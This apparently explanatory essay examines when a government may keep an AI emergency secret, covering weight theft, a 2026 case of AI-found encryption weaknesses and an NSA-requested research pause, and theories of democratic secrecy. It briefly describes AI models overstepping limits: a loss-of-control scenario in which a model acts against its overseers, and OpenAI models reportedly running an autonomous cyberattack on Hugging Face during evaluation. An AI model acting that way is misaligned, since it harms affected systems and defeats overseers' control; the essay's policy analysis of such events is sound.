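# When a Government's Response to an AI Emergency Needs to Be Secret

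## What might be kept secret in an AI emergency, and from whom?

An AI emergency is a fast-moving event involving an AI system or its weights that a government thinks could cause grave harm unless the government acts within hours to weeks. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Officials can give three main reasons for responding without telling the public or the legislature: to avoid alerting a thief, to prevent panic, or to deny information to adversaries. How good each reason is depends on what the government hides and from whom.

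Because the definition uses the word "thinks", nobody outside the government has to agree that there is an emergency. The official who decides that there is one may also want to keep it secret.

### Theft, loss of control and dangerous discoveries

Most of this was hypothetical in 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used scenarios to assess how well the US government could detect and respond to several such events. In the theft scenario, an American developer has built a model so capable that the company plans to halt further work until it has better safeguards. A foreign power, probably with an insider's help, copies the weights and uses the model to build stronger ones. The government can do little after that, because nobody can "unrelease" weights, and containing them may require an agreement among everyone who holds a copy. It can do more before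 the theft by locking down the data center, negotiating with the suspected attacker, or disrupting the attacker's operations.

In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, a company hands much of its AI research to a model. Progress accelerates, and fewer and fewer staff understand the experiments. Eventually the model acts against the people overseeing it. They recommend that the government halt development, secure the weights, and call in AI and national security experts in the first 48 hours after the warning signs appear.

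In a much milder incident since then, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, reported on July 16, 2026 that its systems had been hit by a cyberattack that ran autonomously. Within days OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models were undergoing an evaluation at the time, according to OpenAI (2026). For those few days the public knew about the attack but not who or what was behind it.

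The secret might also be a dangerous discovery, such as a model working out how to break widely used encryption. There is no single file to guard in this case, because the knowledge itself could do harm in the wrong hands. None of the three main scenarios from 2024 quite matches this. The closest concerns biological weapons, but in it the developer publishes a model's weights, and users find a cheap way around its safeguards within months. The discovery case is no longer hypothetical, since US officials spent months of 2026 in private talks with AI companies about findings on encryption.

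Wasil and colleagues feared that a federal employee who heard something alarming would not know whom to tell. They suggested that the AI Safety Institute or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) might regularly interview staff at AI companies. Later, in October 2026, CISA, the standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic spying, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It defines a control incident as, roughly, one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator has set. The guidance lists notifying the government and informing the public as separate steps, so officials could know about an incident without the public being told.

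CISA's role is uncertain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the White House left CISA out of the task force, and that experts said the omission could hamper the group's work with operators of critical infrastructure. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. An intelligence agency now does some of the work that the 2024 proposals would have given to a civilian office.

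### What a government can do, and what it can hide

A government can restrict a model, block its release, act against whoever stole it, order a company to shut it down, or ask a company to pause a line of work. The Trump administration has done at least two of these quietly. It asked AI companies to pause some research, and it has "rejected or pulled back several models," VandeHei reported, adding that the administration's reasons for keeping this quiet were not entirely clear.

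A government sometimes judges that publicly naming an alleged culprit is more useful than staying silent. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the three agencies publicly accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from American systems through large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The accusation did not involve stolen weights, and there was no theft in progress that the agencies needed to keep quiet about.

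A government needs some legal power to issue an order, and a court can test that power. It may not need any to make a request, so there may be no legal document for anyone to disclose or challenge later.

Whichever action officials choose, they could conceal any of the following:

- that there is an emergency at all;
- that the government has acted;
- the legal basis, meaning the statute or other power the government relied on;
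- the methods, such as how an agency noticed a theft or got into the thief's network;
- the outcome, for instance whether the thief still has a copy.

An emergency can be public while the government's response to it stays secret. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment on the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, while others called for more transparency. Readers knew about the incident but could not tell what, if anything, the government was doing about it. An agency could also make its response public but keep its methods secret, for example by announcing that it had stopped a theft without explaining how.

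The audiences a government might keep secrets from also differ. One is the adversary, which may be a thief, a foreign state or, after a loss of control, the AI system itself, if it can read the news or the company's email. Others are the public, the courts, the whole legislature, and a few of the legislature's leaders. The company will usually know at least part of what is happening, because somebody there has to switch the model off.

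A government cannot tell a whole country something without foreign spies learning it too, so keeping a secret from spies means also keeping it from citizens. The legal scholar Pozen (2010) points out in *Deep Secrecy* that the intended targets of a secret will often have less right to the information than the average citizen, in whose name the government acts. Judges and legislators are easier to inform, since officials can brief them behind closed doors.

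Suppose an agency detects a thief halfway through copying a model's weights and is watching the connection. If the thief is alerted too soon, which is called tipping off, they could escape, destroy evidence or finish copying. This is a reason to hide the operation and its methods from the thief, and also from the public, because the thief can read whatever is published. It is a poor reason to hide the legal basis, unless naming the statute would reveal the operation. It is a reason to keep information from a judge or a legislator only if that person might leak it. Some might, but officials have to argue that a leak is likely, and the theft itself is not evidence of that.

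Fear of panic is relevant to whether officials should tell the public about the emergency, but it has almost no bearing on what they should tell a court. If the emergency involves a dangerous discovery, officials will mostly want to keep the finding itself secret. They could often admit that they had asked a company to stop work, although the admission can give others a clue about it.

### Deep and shallow secrets

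Secrets also vary in depth. If the government announces that it has blocked a model but refuses to explain why, its reason is a shallow secret, because people know that something is being withheld. If nobody outside a small circle knows that the government has blocked anything, the block is a deep secret. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties, and Pozen reworked it for governments.

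Someone who faces a deep secret doesn't know that anything is being withheld, and so has no reason to ask questions, go to court, or complain to a representative, as they could with a shallow secret.

Scheppele had in mind one party hiding something from another. A government has many offices and many audiences, so the same secret can be deep for some people and shallow for others. Pozen therefore treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways.

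The first is how many people know that something is being withheld. Each additional person makes the secret shallower and harder to keep. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. Once a newspaper reports that the CIA is preparing an unnamed covert action, thousands of readers can pool their guesses. Outsiders uncover shallow secrets more easily, and that is a real practical reason to keep a secret deep.

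The depth of a secret also depends on what sort of people know it. Officers of one intelligence agency tend to share a background and a habit of discretion. If a few Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, also learn of a secret plan, they may object to it and even stop it. By this measure, a pause in AI research that thirty NSA officials know about is a deeper secret than one known to thirty people spread across the NSA, a civilian agency, an inspector general's office and a committee of Congress.

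How much people know is harder to determine. Published rules for keeping secrets (called second-order publicity) help outsiders guess what officials may be doing, but only if the rules give fair warning of it. During the Second World War, Americans expected their government to develop weapons in secret, but hardly anyone could have expected an atomic bomb. Whether the bomb program was a deep secret depends on whether one describes it as weapons research or as nuclear weapons research, and Pozen admits that he has no general rule for choosing the description. The same problem arises with AI. A citizen who knew that federal agencies test new models would not have inferred that the administration had turned several down.

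The last measure is how soon people know. Disclosure matters most while outsiders can still affect the decision. If the public learns of the assassination the morning after, the plot was a deep secret while it could still be stopped. This measure is hard to meet in an AI emergency because officials may have only two days to decide. Pozen accepts that delayed disclosure is sometimes the best option. But if the public must wait, any outside check during those two days has to come from people whom officials can tell in confidence.

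Pozen concludes that deep secrets are much harder to defend than shallow ones, though he allows that some deep secrets may be harmless and that some shallow ones are objectionable because of what they conceal. A program that the executive discloses to the other branches but not to the public falls somewhere in the middle of his scale.

### Telling legislators in confidence

US law has a procedure for putting some secrets in that middle position. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), the executive must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The strictest rules concern covert action, which the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions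 abroad while hiding the government's role. The President must approve covert action in a written "finding" and normally report the finding to both committees before the action begins. If there is no time to write one, officials must record the decision as the President makes it and produce the written finding within 48 hours.

In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests," the President may restrict the report to eight people, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The President must give them written reasons for the restriction and, within 180 days, either give every committee member access to the finding or provide a new statement of reasons. The President must also tell the other committee members that a restricted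 finding exists and describe it in general terms, which makes it what Pozen calls a shallow secret to them rather than a deep one. The statute sets no deadline for this notice.

The U.S. Code also allows for cases where the President gives no advance notice to anyone in Congress. The President must then fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute does not specify a number of days.

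Congressional briefings on other sensitive intelligence work are partly a matter of custom. Agencies sometimes brief only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, known as the Gang of Four, and may do so orally. No statute requires these briefings, and the committees have reportedly accepted the practice, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies also brief the Gang of Eight on some especially sensitive activities that are not covert action.

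It is unclear how much of this would apply in an AI emergency. A secret operation against a foreign thief's servers might well count as covert action, but officials could classify it as a traditional military activity, law enforcement or counterintelligence, all of which the definition exempts. As worded, the covert action rules seem not to cover a private request that an American company stop its research, since the request's immediate effect would be in the United States. The broader duty to inform the committees might cover the request if it formed part of an intelligence activity. But under the directive that governs those reports, each intelligence agency determines which of its own activities it has to report.

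## What happened when AI findings about encryption were kept secret in 2026?

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, found weaknesses in some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, and for months hardly anyone else knew. On December 2 the government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption but did not say what they were. Officials wanted everyone to replace the weak encryption, but it is hard to tell people what to replace without hinting at where the weaknesses are.

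Internet security depends heavily on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening, and lets a computer check who signed a message or a software update. Each method relies on a mathematical problem that nobody is supposed to be able to solve in a reasonable time. RSA, an older method, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

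Most organizations expected to have years to switch. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that President Trump signed an order in June that gave agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to the new way of agreeing on keys and until 2031 to change their signatures.

### The findings and the pause

The administration and the leading AI companies began their private conversations in the summer, according to VandeHei. At least three companies took part: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute at NIST, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

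The companies later spoke of weaknesses rather than a working attack, which fits this account. A weakness means that an attack needs less computing power than cryptographers had believed, though it may still need more than almost anyone has.

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Faisal (2026) summarizes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and use it to make progress on breaking encryption.

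The companies seem to have stopped at different times. Anthropic paused its work in October and Google's nearly stopped in November, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). OpenAI had paused by November 30, when the news site The Information reported it. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, Wheatley (2026) dates the NSA's order to the week of the public warning, but also reports that Anthropic stopped in October at the NSA's request, so the later date is probably a mistake.

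For most of this period the findings were a deep secret in Pozen's sense. That changed in late November, when rumors spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA. Faisal notes that the NSA had already made its request by then.

### The warning of December 2

Anthropic made the rumors harder to interpret on November 30 by publishing a different result, about lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. The company had shown the work in advance to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, and it said the method posed no practical threat. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. So the public heard on Monday that the new standards were slightly less trustworthy than they had seemed, and on Wednesday that everyone should adopt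 them quickly. Matishak and Martin, writing that Wednesday, could not tell whether the government's warning was about Anthropic's paper. Three days later, the companies said the secret findings were unrelated to the paper.

That Wednesday the NSA published a press release and a technical advisory, both mainly for the people who run national security systems, such as classified and military networks. It also issued a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office. Late that night, according to a news report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) urged organizations in general to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible."

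By this point, more people knew something. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the companies' appeal followed private briefings. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said that Cloudflare had received one and could not yet give all the details. The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Nobody has published the dates, so it is unclear whether more people were told gradually over the autumn or all at once in the last few days.

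The official documents described the danger in two ways. The NSA's press release said that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." The joint statement said that recent advances in "SI" did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, as EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) explains, and the administration writes it where most people would write AI.)

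These sentences are compatible. The first gives no date for the possible harm and includes quantum computers in the threat. The second rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It would still be true if a rich state could already attack a few chosen targets, or if many attackers could afford an attack in a few years.

*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) suggests the former. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, thought the attack might be barely practical and so expensive that few organizations could run it. He also thought the agencies had written the joint statement to tell the general public not to panic, while the NSA's other documents were for specialists. In VandeHei's account, the companies also told officials that the obstacle was computing power, which supports this reading.

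Many readers did not read that far. In *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that the NSA's announcement suggested an "imminent threat." Futurism, which published that article, also ran a headline saying that, according to the NSA, AI labs had broken major encryption protocols. Matishak and Martin point out that this claim does not appear in the NSA's guidance.

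### Guessing which encryption was weak

In its advisory, the NSA told operators to list the public-key methods they use and look for any that its rules do not approve, such as elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and the EdDSA signature scheme. Valsorda found that the list covered P-256 and the Curve25519 family, the 256-bit curves that protect most web connections not yet using post-quantum methods, but not RSA. The NSA also permitted a hybrid that combines one of these older curves with ML-KEM. It had previously recommended against such hybrids, and Valsorda took the change as a sign of haste, because the hybrid is the most widely available protection.

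He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no major advance in quantum computing.

This was good reasoning, but it doesn't settle the matter. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA's current rules approve none of the listed methods for national security systems, so the list may partly restate an existing rule. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several other clues, which pointed in different directions. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They often use it for any attack that takes clearly less work than the designers intended, even if the attack is impractical. Prince advised people to assume that both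 RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the advisories and that this was a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

In his first post, Prince told people "do not ignore this." He then walked it back and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines, which were not very clear, according to Shostack (2026) in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*.

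Within two days, outsiders had a plausible answer about the 256-bit curves and conflicting answers about RSA. Pozen would expect this once a deep secret becomes a shallow one. But none of the outsiders' guesses revealed how the attack works.

### Markets and standards on December 3

Bitcoin fell by as much as 14% on Thursday, December 3, to below $51,000 for the first time in more than two years, then recovered to about $54,000. Ether, another large cryptocurrency, fell by as much as 10%, then partly recovered. Shares in Strategy, the company that holds the most bitcoin, dropped 13%, while the crypto companies Coinbase and Circle each lost about 8%. These figures are from Hedgeweek's *Bitcoin plunges 14% as US security warning raises encryption fears*, which cites the Financial Times. Wheatley reports larger falls, of more than 20% for bitcoin and 15% for ether, but ties them to a disclosure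 on Friday. Perhaps those numbers cover a longer period. The Thursday figures are safer to use.

Bitcoin had already lost almost $1.5 trillion in value since its peak the year before, by Tangermann's account. It is also unusually hard to repair, because a change to its underlying technology needs agreement across a decentralized network, and Hedgeweek notes that there is no agreed timetable for one. In April, Google research had suggested that a quantum computer might need fewer resources than expected to break such systems. Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at Bernstein, said that bitcoin's price had become a prediction market on whether developers would upgrade it before quantum computers arrive. The difficulty of upgrading bitcoin and the Google research were both reasons to worry about its encryption, so they help to explain why the price fell so sharply after the warning. Neither Hedgeweek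 nor Tangermann names an unrelated event that might have caused the fall.

Some of the selling may have been rational, because Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that Valsorda thought was in trouble. Other holders took precautions instead of selling. According to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes, four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure address formats that Thursday. The four transfers were worth a little over $10 million at that day's prices.

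NIST, which sets the civilian standards, was the obvious body to explain all this. At about 5:30 that afternoon, it posted a short statement saying that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported, that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and that organizations should "aggressively accelerate" their move to them (NIST, 2026). Soghoian points out that the statement names no algorithms and seems to address only the lattice paper that Anthropic had published, not the secret findings. NIST did promise a faster timetable for retiring the older standards. When Soghoian looked, NIST had not linked to the statement from its home page or its news pages.

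Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more forthcoming. He told the Financial Times that there had been a new and valid discovery, but that it posed no immediate threat. The newspaper also reported that day that OpenAI and Anthropic had made the findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that the center said the discovery concerned algorithms in current use other than the new standards.

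### What the companies confirmed, and what stayed secret

The two companies confirmed this on Saturday, December 5, in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on its website. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They also said the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not "an immediate threat to the public." This differs slightly from the agencies' statement, because the companies left out the word "widespread" and denied only a threat to the public. A particular government or bank might still be at risk from a well-funded attacker.

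The White House shared the statement on social media, along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who praised the companies for cooperating with the government. VandeHei thought government and industry were trying that day to warn the public about AI's advances without causing panic.

By December 7 the main facts stood as follows.

| | What officials or the companies published | What came out in other ways |
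|---|---|---|
| Existence of the findings | Confirmed on December 2 | Online rumors in late November |
| Who made them | Unnamed AI companies on December 2; Anthropic and OpenAI on December 5 | Press report on December 3 |
| Which algorithms are weak | Only that the post-quantum standards are unaffected | Inferences from the NSA's list; Schneier's unnamed source |
| How the attack works | Nothing | Nothing |
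| When the discoveries happened | "In recent months" | Press report of private talks since the summer |
| The NSA's request for a pause | Nothing in the statements of December 2, 3 or 5 | Press reports from December 3 onward |

The companies said openly that they were withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They had an obvious reason to hide the methods, but their reason for hiding the dates is less clear. The dates might help a rival work out which model was responsible, but they would also show how long the government and the companies waited before warning anyone.

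The joint statement did not mention a pause. It defended testing models for this ability as a way to find weaknesses early, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Geo News described this as a hint of tension with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more accommodating in a podcast the next day. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had correctly decided that it should determine "who sees what when."

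The NSA may want to make some of this secrecy permanent. According to the same report, it is considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Another proposal would limit ordinary customers' use of commercial AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA has shown its proposals to AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified.

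### Did telling people half of it help?

Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the government had released enough to frighten people but too little for them to act sensibly. As he understood it, those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked being shut out of the biggest event in their field if they spoke out. Most academic cryptographers therefore said little, and the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which much of the profession distrusts. Soghoian expected the panic to produce a rushed upgrade on the scale of the Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. Rushing would cost more and could knock out important systems.

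The main defense is that the warning gave people time to make repairs before anyone could exploit the weaknesses. Some have begun. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now, and Google and Mozilla are also speeding up their plans. VandeHei called the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking" and reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

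That is a good argument for giving the warning, but a weaker one for the months of silence before it. When researchers find an ordinary software bug, they often agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw from the public while the vendor repairs it. A weakness in mathematics can't be repaired in secret this way, because every organization using the method has to replace it, and most will not hurry until someone tells them to. NIST had already approved the replacements. The NSA itself warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later, and an upgrade in December cannot protect messages they recorded in September. Officials may have needed some of those months to check the findings and make sure that the new standards did not share the weakness, but outsiders cannot judge how many without knowing the discovery dates.

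The secrecy about the method is easier to defend after December 2, since an engineer can replace an algorithm without knowing how to attack it. But it helps to know which algorithm to replace first. A company that cannot adopt the new standards quickly might use a larger RSA key or the P-384 curve as a stopgap, as the NSA's guidance allows, but whether that is worth the trouble depends on what is weak. Valsorda could make an informed guess because he knew the NSA's earlier rules well. A hostile intelligence service presumably employs people who could do the same, but a hospital's IT department probably doesn't. Refusing to name the algorithms may therefore have withheld more from the people who needed to make repairs than from the most capable adversaries.

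Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies found them. If it did and kept quiet to exploit them, the secret is much older than the summer of 2026. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but a British official might not know everything the NSA's mathematicians have found. Only people with access to classified information can answer the question.

### Whether Congress knew

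The public record does not show whether or when anyone told a member of Congress about the findings or the pause before December 2. VandeHei's account of the private talks mentions the companies and two agencies but no legislators. That omission is weak evidence either way, because the intelligence committees are often briefed in confidence and a briefing could easily have left no public trace.

Two senators raised related dangers while the findings were still secret. On November 17, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton to ask for a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). They warned that AI was finding and exploiting software weaknesses faster than many organizations could respond. Clayton oversees the NSA, which had already asked at least one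 company to stop its research on encryption. The letter doesn't show whether either senator knew about that request.

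## What must a democracy be able to say for a secret it keeps?

Some policies fail if a government publishes them, but citizens cannot judge a policy they cannot see. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson treated this as a dilemma, because people reasonably want both accountable officials and policies that work.

*Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) uses the months before Pearl Harbor to show how disclosing a secret can inform one debate but leave later ones less informed. American codebreakers broke Japan's diplomatic codes in 1940. If the government had published what it was reading, Americans could have debated war with better information. But Japan would have changed its codes, and Americans would have known less in every later debate. Chinen worries that officials can repeat this argument every year and never disclose anything.

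A government could escape the dilemma by dropping either the policy or accountability. Thompson, in Chinen's account, prefers "lifting the veil of secrecy just enough" to keep some of each. The government can disclose the secret late, so that people can at least judge the officials afterwards, or disclose only part of it. Thompson's own examples of partial secrets are rather far from national security. One is the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Courts do sometimes excuse such ignorance, but he thinks it is useful for people to go on believing the maxim.

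Thompson also wants second-order publicity, meaning that citizens and their representatives should openly debate and approve the rules for keeping secrets. He accepts a secret only if it promotes democratic discussion of a policy's merits and people can deliberate about whether it does. Read literally, this test would allow hardly any emergency secrets. Hiding an investigation from a thief, for example, doesn't promote such discussion. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) quotes an earlier formula by Thompson and Amy Gutmann that is easier to apply: the policy must need the secrecy, and the public must be able to debate whether it does and in what form.

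Thompson admits that second-order publicity doesn't always work. Sometimes the controversial part of a policy is specific to one occasion, has irreversible effects, and would wreck the policy if it came out. Sabotaging a foreign thief's servers might be such a case. A public debate about sabotage in general would not settle whether to attack particular servers in a particular country in a given week. In other cases, even a general debate gives too much away. If Congress had debated in the autumn of 2026 whether to hide AI findings about elliptic curves, foreign codebreakers would have learned where to look from the title of the hearing.

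For such cases, Thompson suggests either trusting representatives to review the policy in private or debating it publicly in general terms. He concedes that neither usually provides enough accountability.

### Kant's publicity test

Unlike second-order publicity, which requires a real debate, an older test from Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) requires only an imaginary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives Kant's formula: actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity." A maxim is the rule a person acts on. Kant imagines a large state that plans to annex a small neighbor because the neighbor's land divides its territory. If the large state announced this rule, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took that as a sign that the rule was unjust.

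The test applies to the rule and not to the act, so a secret act can be acceptable under a public rule. If police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects would leave before it, but police can still publish the rule that they raid criminal gangs without warning. Some agencies go further and refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which American lawyers call a Glomar response. This answer hides even the existence of a secret, but the legislature can still publish the rule that allows it and the grounds for using it.

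Kant doesn't specify how general the rule should be. The legal philosopher David Luban pointed out in 1996 that the more generally officials state a rule, the more easily it survives publication. If they must be as precise as "we will raid the warehouse on Tuesday," the test forbids ordinary police work, but if they may be as vague as "we will do whatever public safety requires," it forbids almost nothing.

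The test is also easier for the powerful to pass. Kant observed that a ruler with irresistible force can announce that rebels will die, because the announcement does the ruler no harm. The same large state could publish its plan to take over its neighbor if it knew that nobody would help the neighbor. So passing the test proves little, and Kant claimed only that failing it shows a rule to be wrong.

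As a repair, Luban suggests looking at why publication would defeat the rule. The failure is a sign of injustice only if the people who would frustrate the rule have, at least in part, morally good grounds. Small states that unite against a conqueror have such grounds, but a mafioso who hides from the police does not. If a doctrine would fail in public only because people prefer simpler doctrines, its failure is weak evidence of injustice. Luban also thought that officials are more likely to make policies that could survive publicity if they expect some, which is a reason to hold an actual debate rather than only imagine one.

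Deep secrets are hard to justify under either version. Pozen notes that officials may value a deep secret because describing the policy even in general terms would ruin it. They therefore cannot defend the policy to the people it affects.

### A 30-day rule for stolen weights

Suppose a legislature is considering this rule: the government may hide a theft of model weights for up to 30 days.

The rule would still work if it were published. Its likely purpose is to keep a thief from learning that an agency has noticed the theft. A thief who reads the rule learns that the government might be watching even when it says nothing, and some thieves might hurry as a result. But no thief could tell from the rule whether an agency had noticed his own theft. A notice that the government was hiding the theft it found on Tuesday would not work, but that failure would depend on the thief's running away,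 and by Luban's standard it doesn't count against the government.

The time limit itself can reveal information to a thief. If the 30 days ran from the theft and the government always obeyed the rule, a thief who had heard nothing by day 31 could conclude that nobody had noticed. It would be better to count from the day the government detects the theft, because the thief doesn't know that date. But the public doesn't know it either, so somebody outside the agency would need to hold a dated record. Otherwise officials could choose whatever start date they liked.

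As worded, the rule also gives no reason for the silence. Officials could use it to watch the thief, but they could also use it to avoid embarrassment before an election, or to let the company raise money from investors who hadn't heard about the theft. Voters and investors who learned of those last two purposes would object, with good reason, and their objections would defeat the plan. So "hide a theft for up to 30 days while disclosure would help the thief escape" passes the test as Luban reads it, but "hide a theft for 30 days to protect the company's share price" fails, even though the silence could last just as long. The legislature should therefore write the purpose into the rule.

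Kant's publicity test cannot be used to set the number of days. A legislature could publish a rule allowing ten years of silence, and publication would no more defeat that rule than one allowing 30 days. In places Kant seems to have had a stronger test in mind, which a rule passes only if a fully rational public could accept it. Ten years would probably fail this stronger test, because other AI companies would want to know quickly that somebody was stealing model weights and how. Even 30 days might fail unless officials could warn those companies in confidence.

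The published rule would at least make the secret shallower, because people would know that the government might be hiding a theft at any moment, though not whether it actually was.

But the rule covers only the theft, not what the government may do to the thief in those 30 days, which could be more controversial.

### Can an outsider check the secret?

Someone has to check the detection date and the claim that disclosure would help the thief. The political theorist Rahul Sagar objects that overseers who depend on the executive for their information cannot check its secrets well. In the 30-day case, a judge might have only the agency's word for when it found the theft, what the thief was doing, and why a warning would be disastrous. Officials also tend to "exaggerat[e] the need for secrecy," as Sagar says in a passage Mokrosinska quotes.

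Mokrosinska observes that judges tend to defer to the executive in a crisis. She also cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who think that what counts as an emergency is a political judgment that courts aren't competent to make.

This objection is serious, but some overseers depend on the agency less than others. If someone steals a company's model weights, a judge or a committee with the right powers could examine the company's logs and question its staff without going through the agency. Later review also helps, because an official who knows that an inspector will read the whole file on day 30 has some reason not to exaggerate on day one. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) proposes adversarial practices for catching unjustified secrecy, and a government might apply that idea by appointing a security-cleared lawyer whose only job is to argue for disclosure.

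Pozen imagines the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, hiding news of a virus. He argues that the agency may know better than anyone how the timing of disclosure would affect public health, but it has no special skill at weighing health against everything else people care about. In the same way, the NSA may be the best judge of what a thief will do after a warning, but not of whether that matters more than telling a hospital that criminals may soon have the model. An overseer can weigh those interests without matching the agency's technical knowledge.

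Pozen adds that different kinds of officials represent the public in different ways, so a secret has somewhat more democratic legitimacy when more officials, and more kinds of officials, know it, even if the public never does.

The reply to Sagar is weaker when the secret is a discovery. In the 2026 encryption case, most of the people who could assess the findings worked for the agencies or the companies, or had promised to keep quiet. An overseer could have questioned Anthropic and OpenAI separately from the NSA, but all three had reasons to keep the details secret. Independent cryptographers could have helped only if someone had given them access to the findings.

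### Does necessity give a government authority?

Suppose day 30 arrives and the agency says it needs another month because this thief is unusually dangerous. The legislature didn't foresee such a thief. May the government keep silent anyway?

In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), published on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Leiden University philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that necessity cannot authorize a democracy to keep secrets. She starts with the fact that people usually defend such secrets by weighing public safety against citizens' right to hold officials to account. A right is not supposed to give way whenever breaking it would do more good, so the defenders say that it holds until the consequences of respecting it become bad enough. Philosophers call this position threshold deontology.

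In politics, the state usually sets the threshold for overriding a right. When an unforeseen threat arrives, officials decide that they must lower the threshold to deal with it. They can do the same for each later threat, until the right no longer protects anybody. Mokrosinska holds that political authority differs from mere power because principles limit it. A permission that expands to fit each new threat is not a limit, so an appeal to necessity cannot supply that authority.

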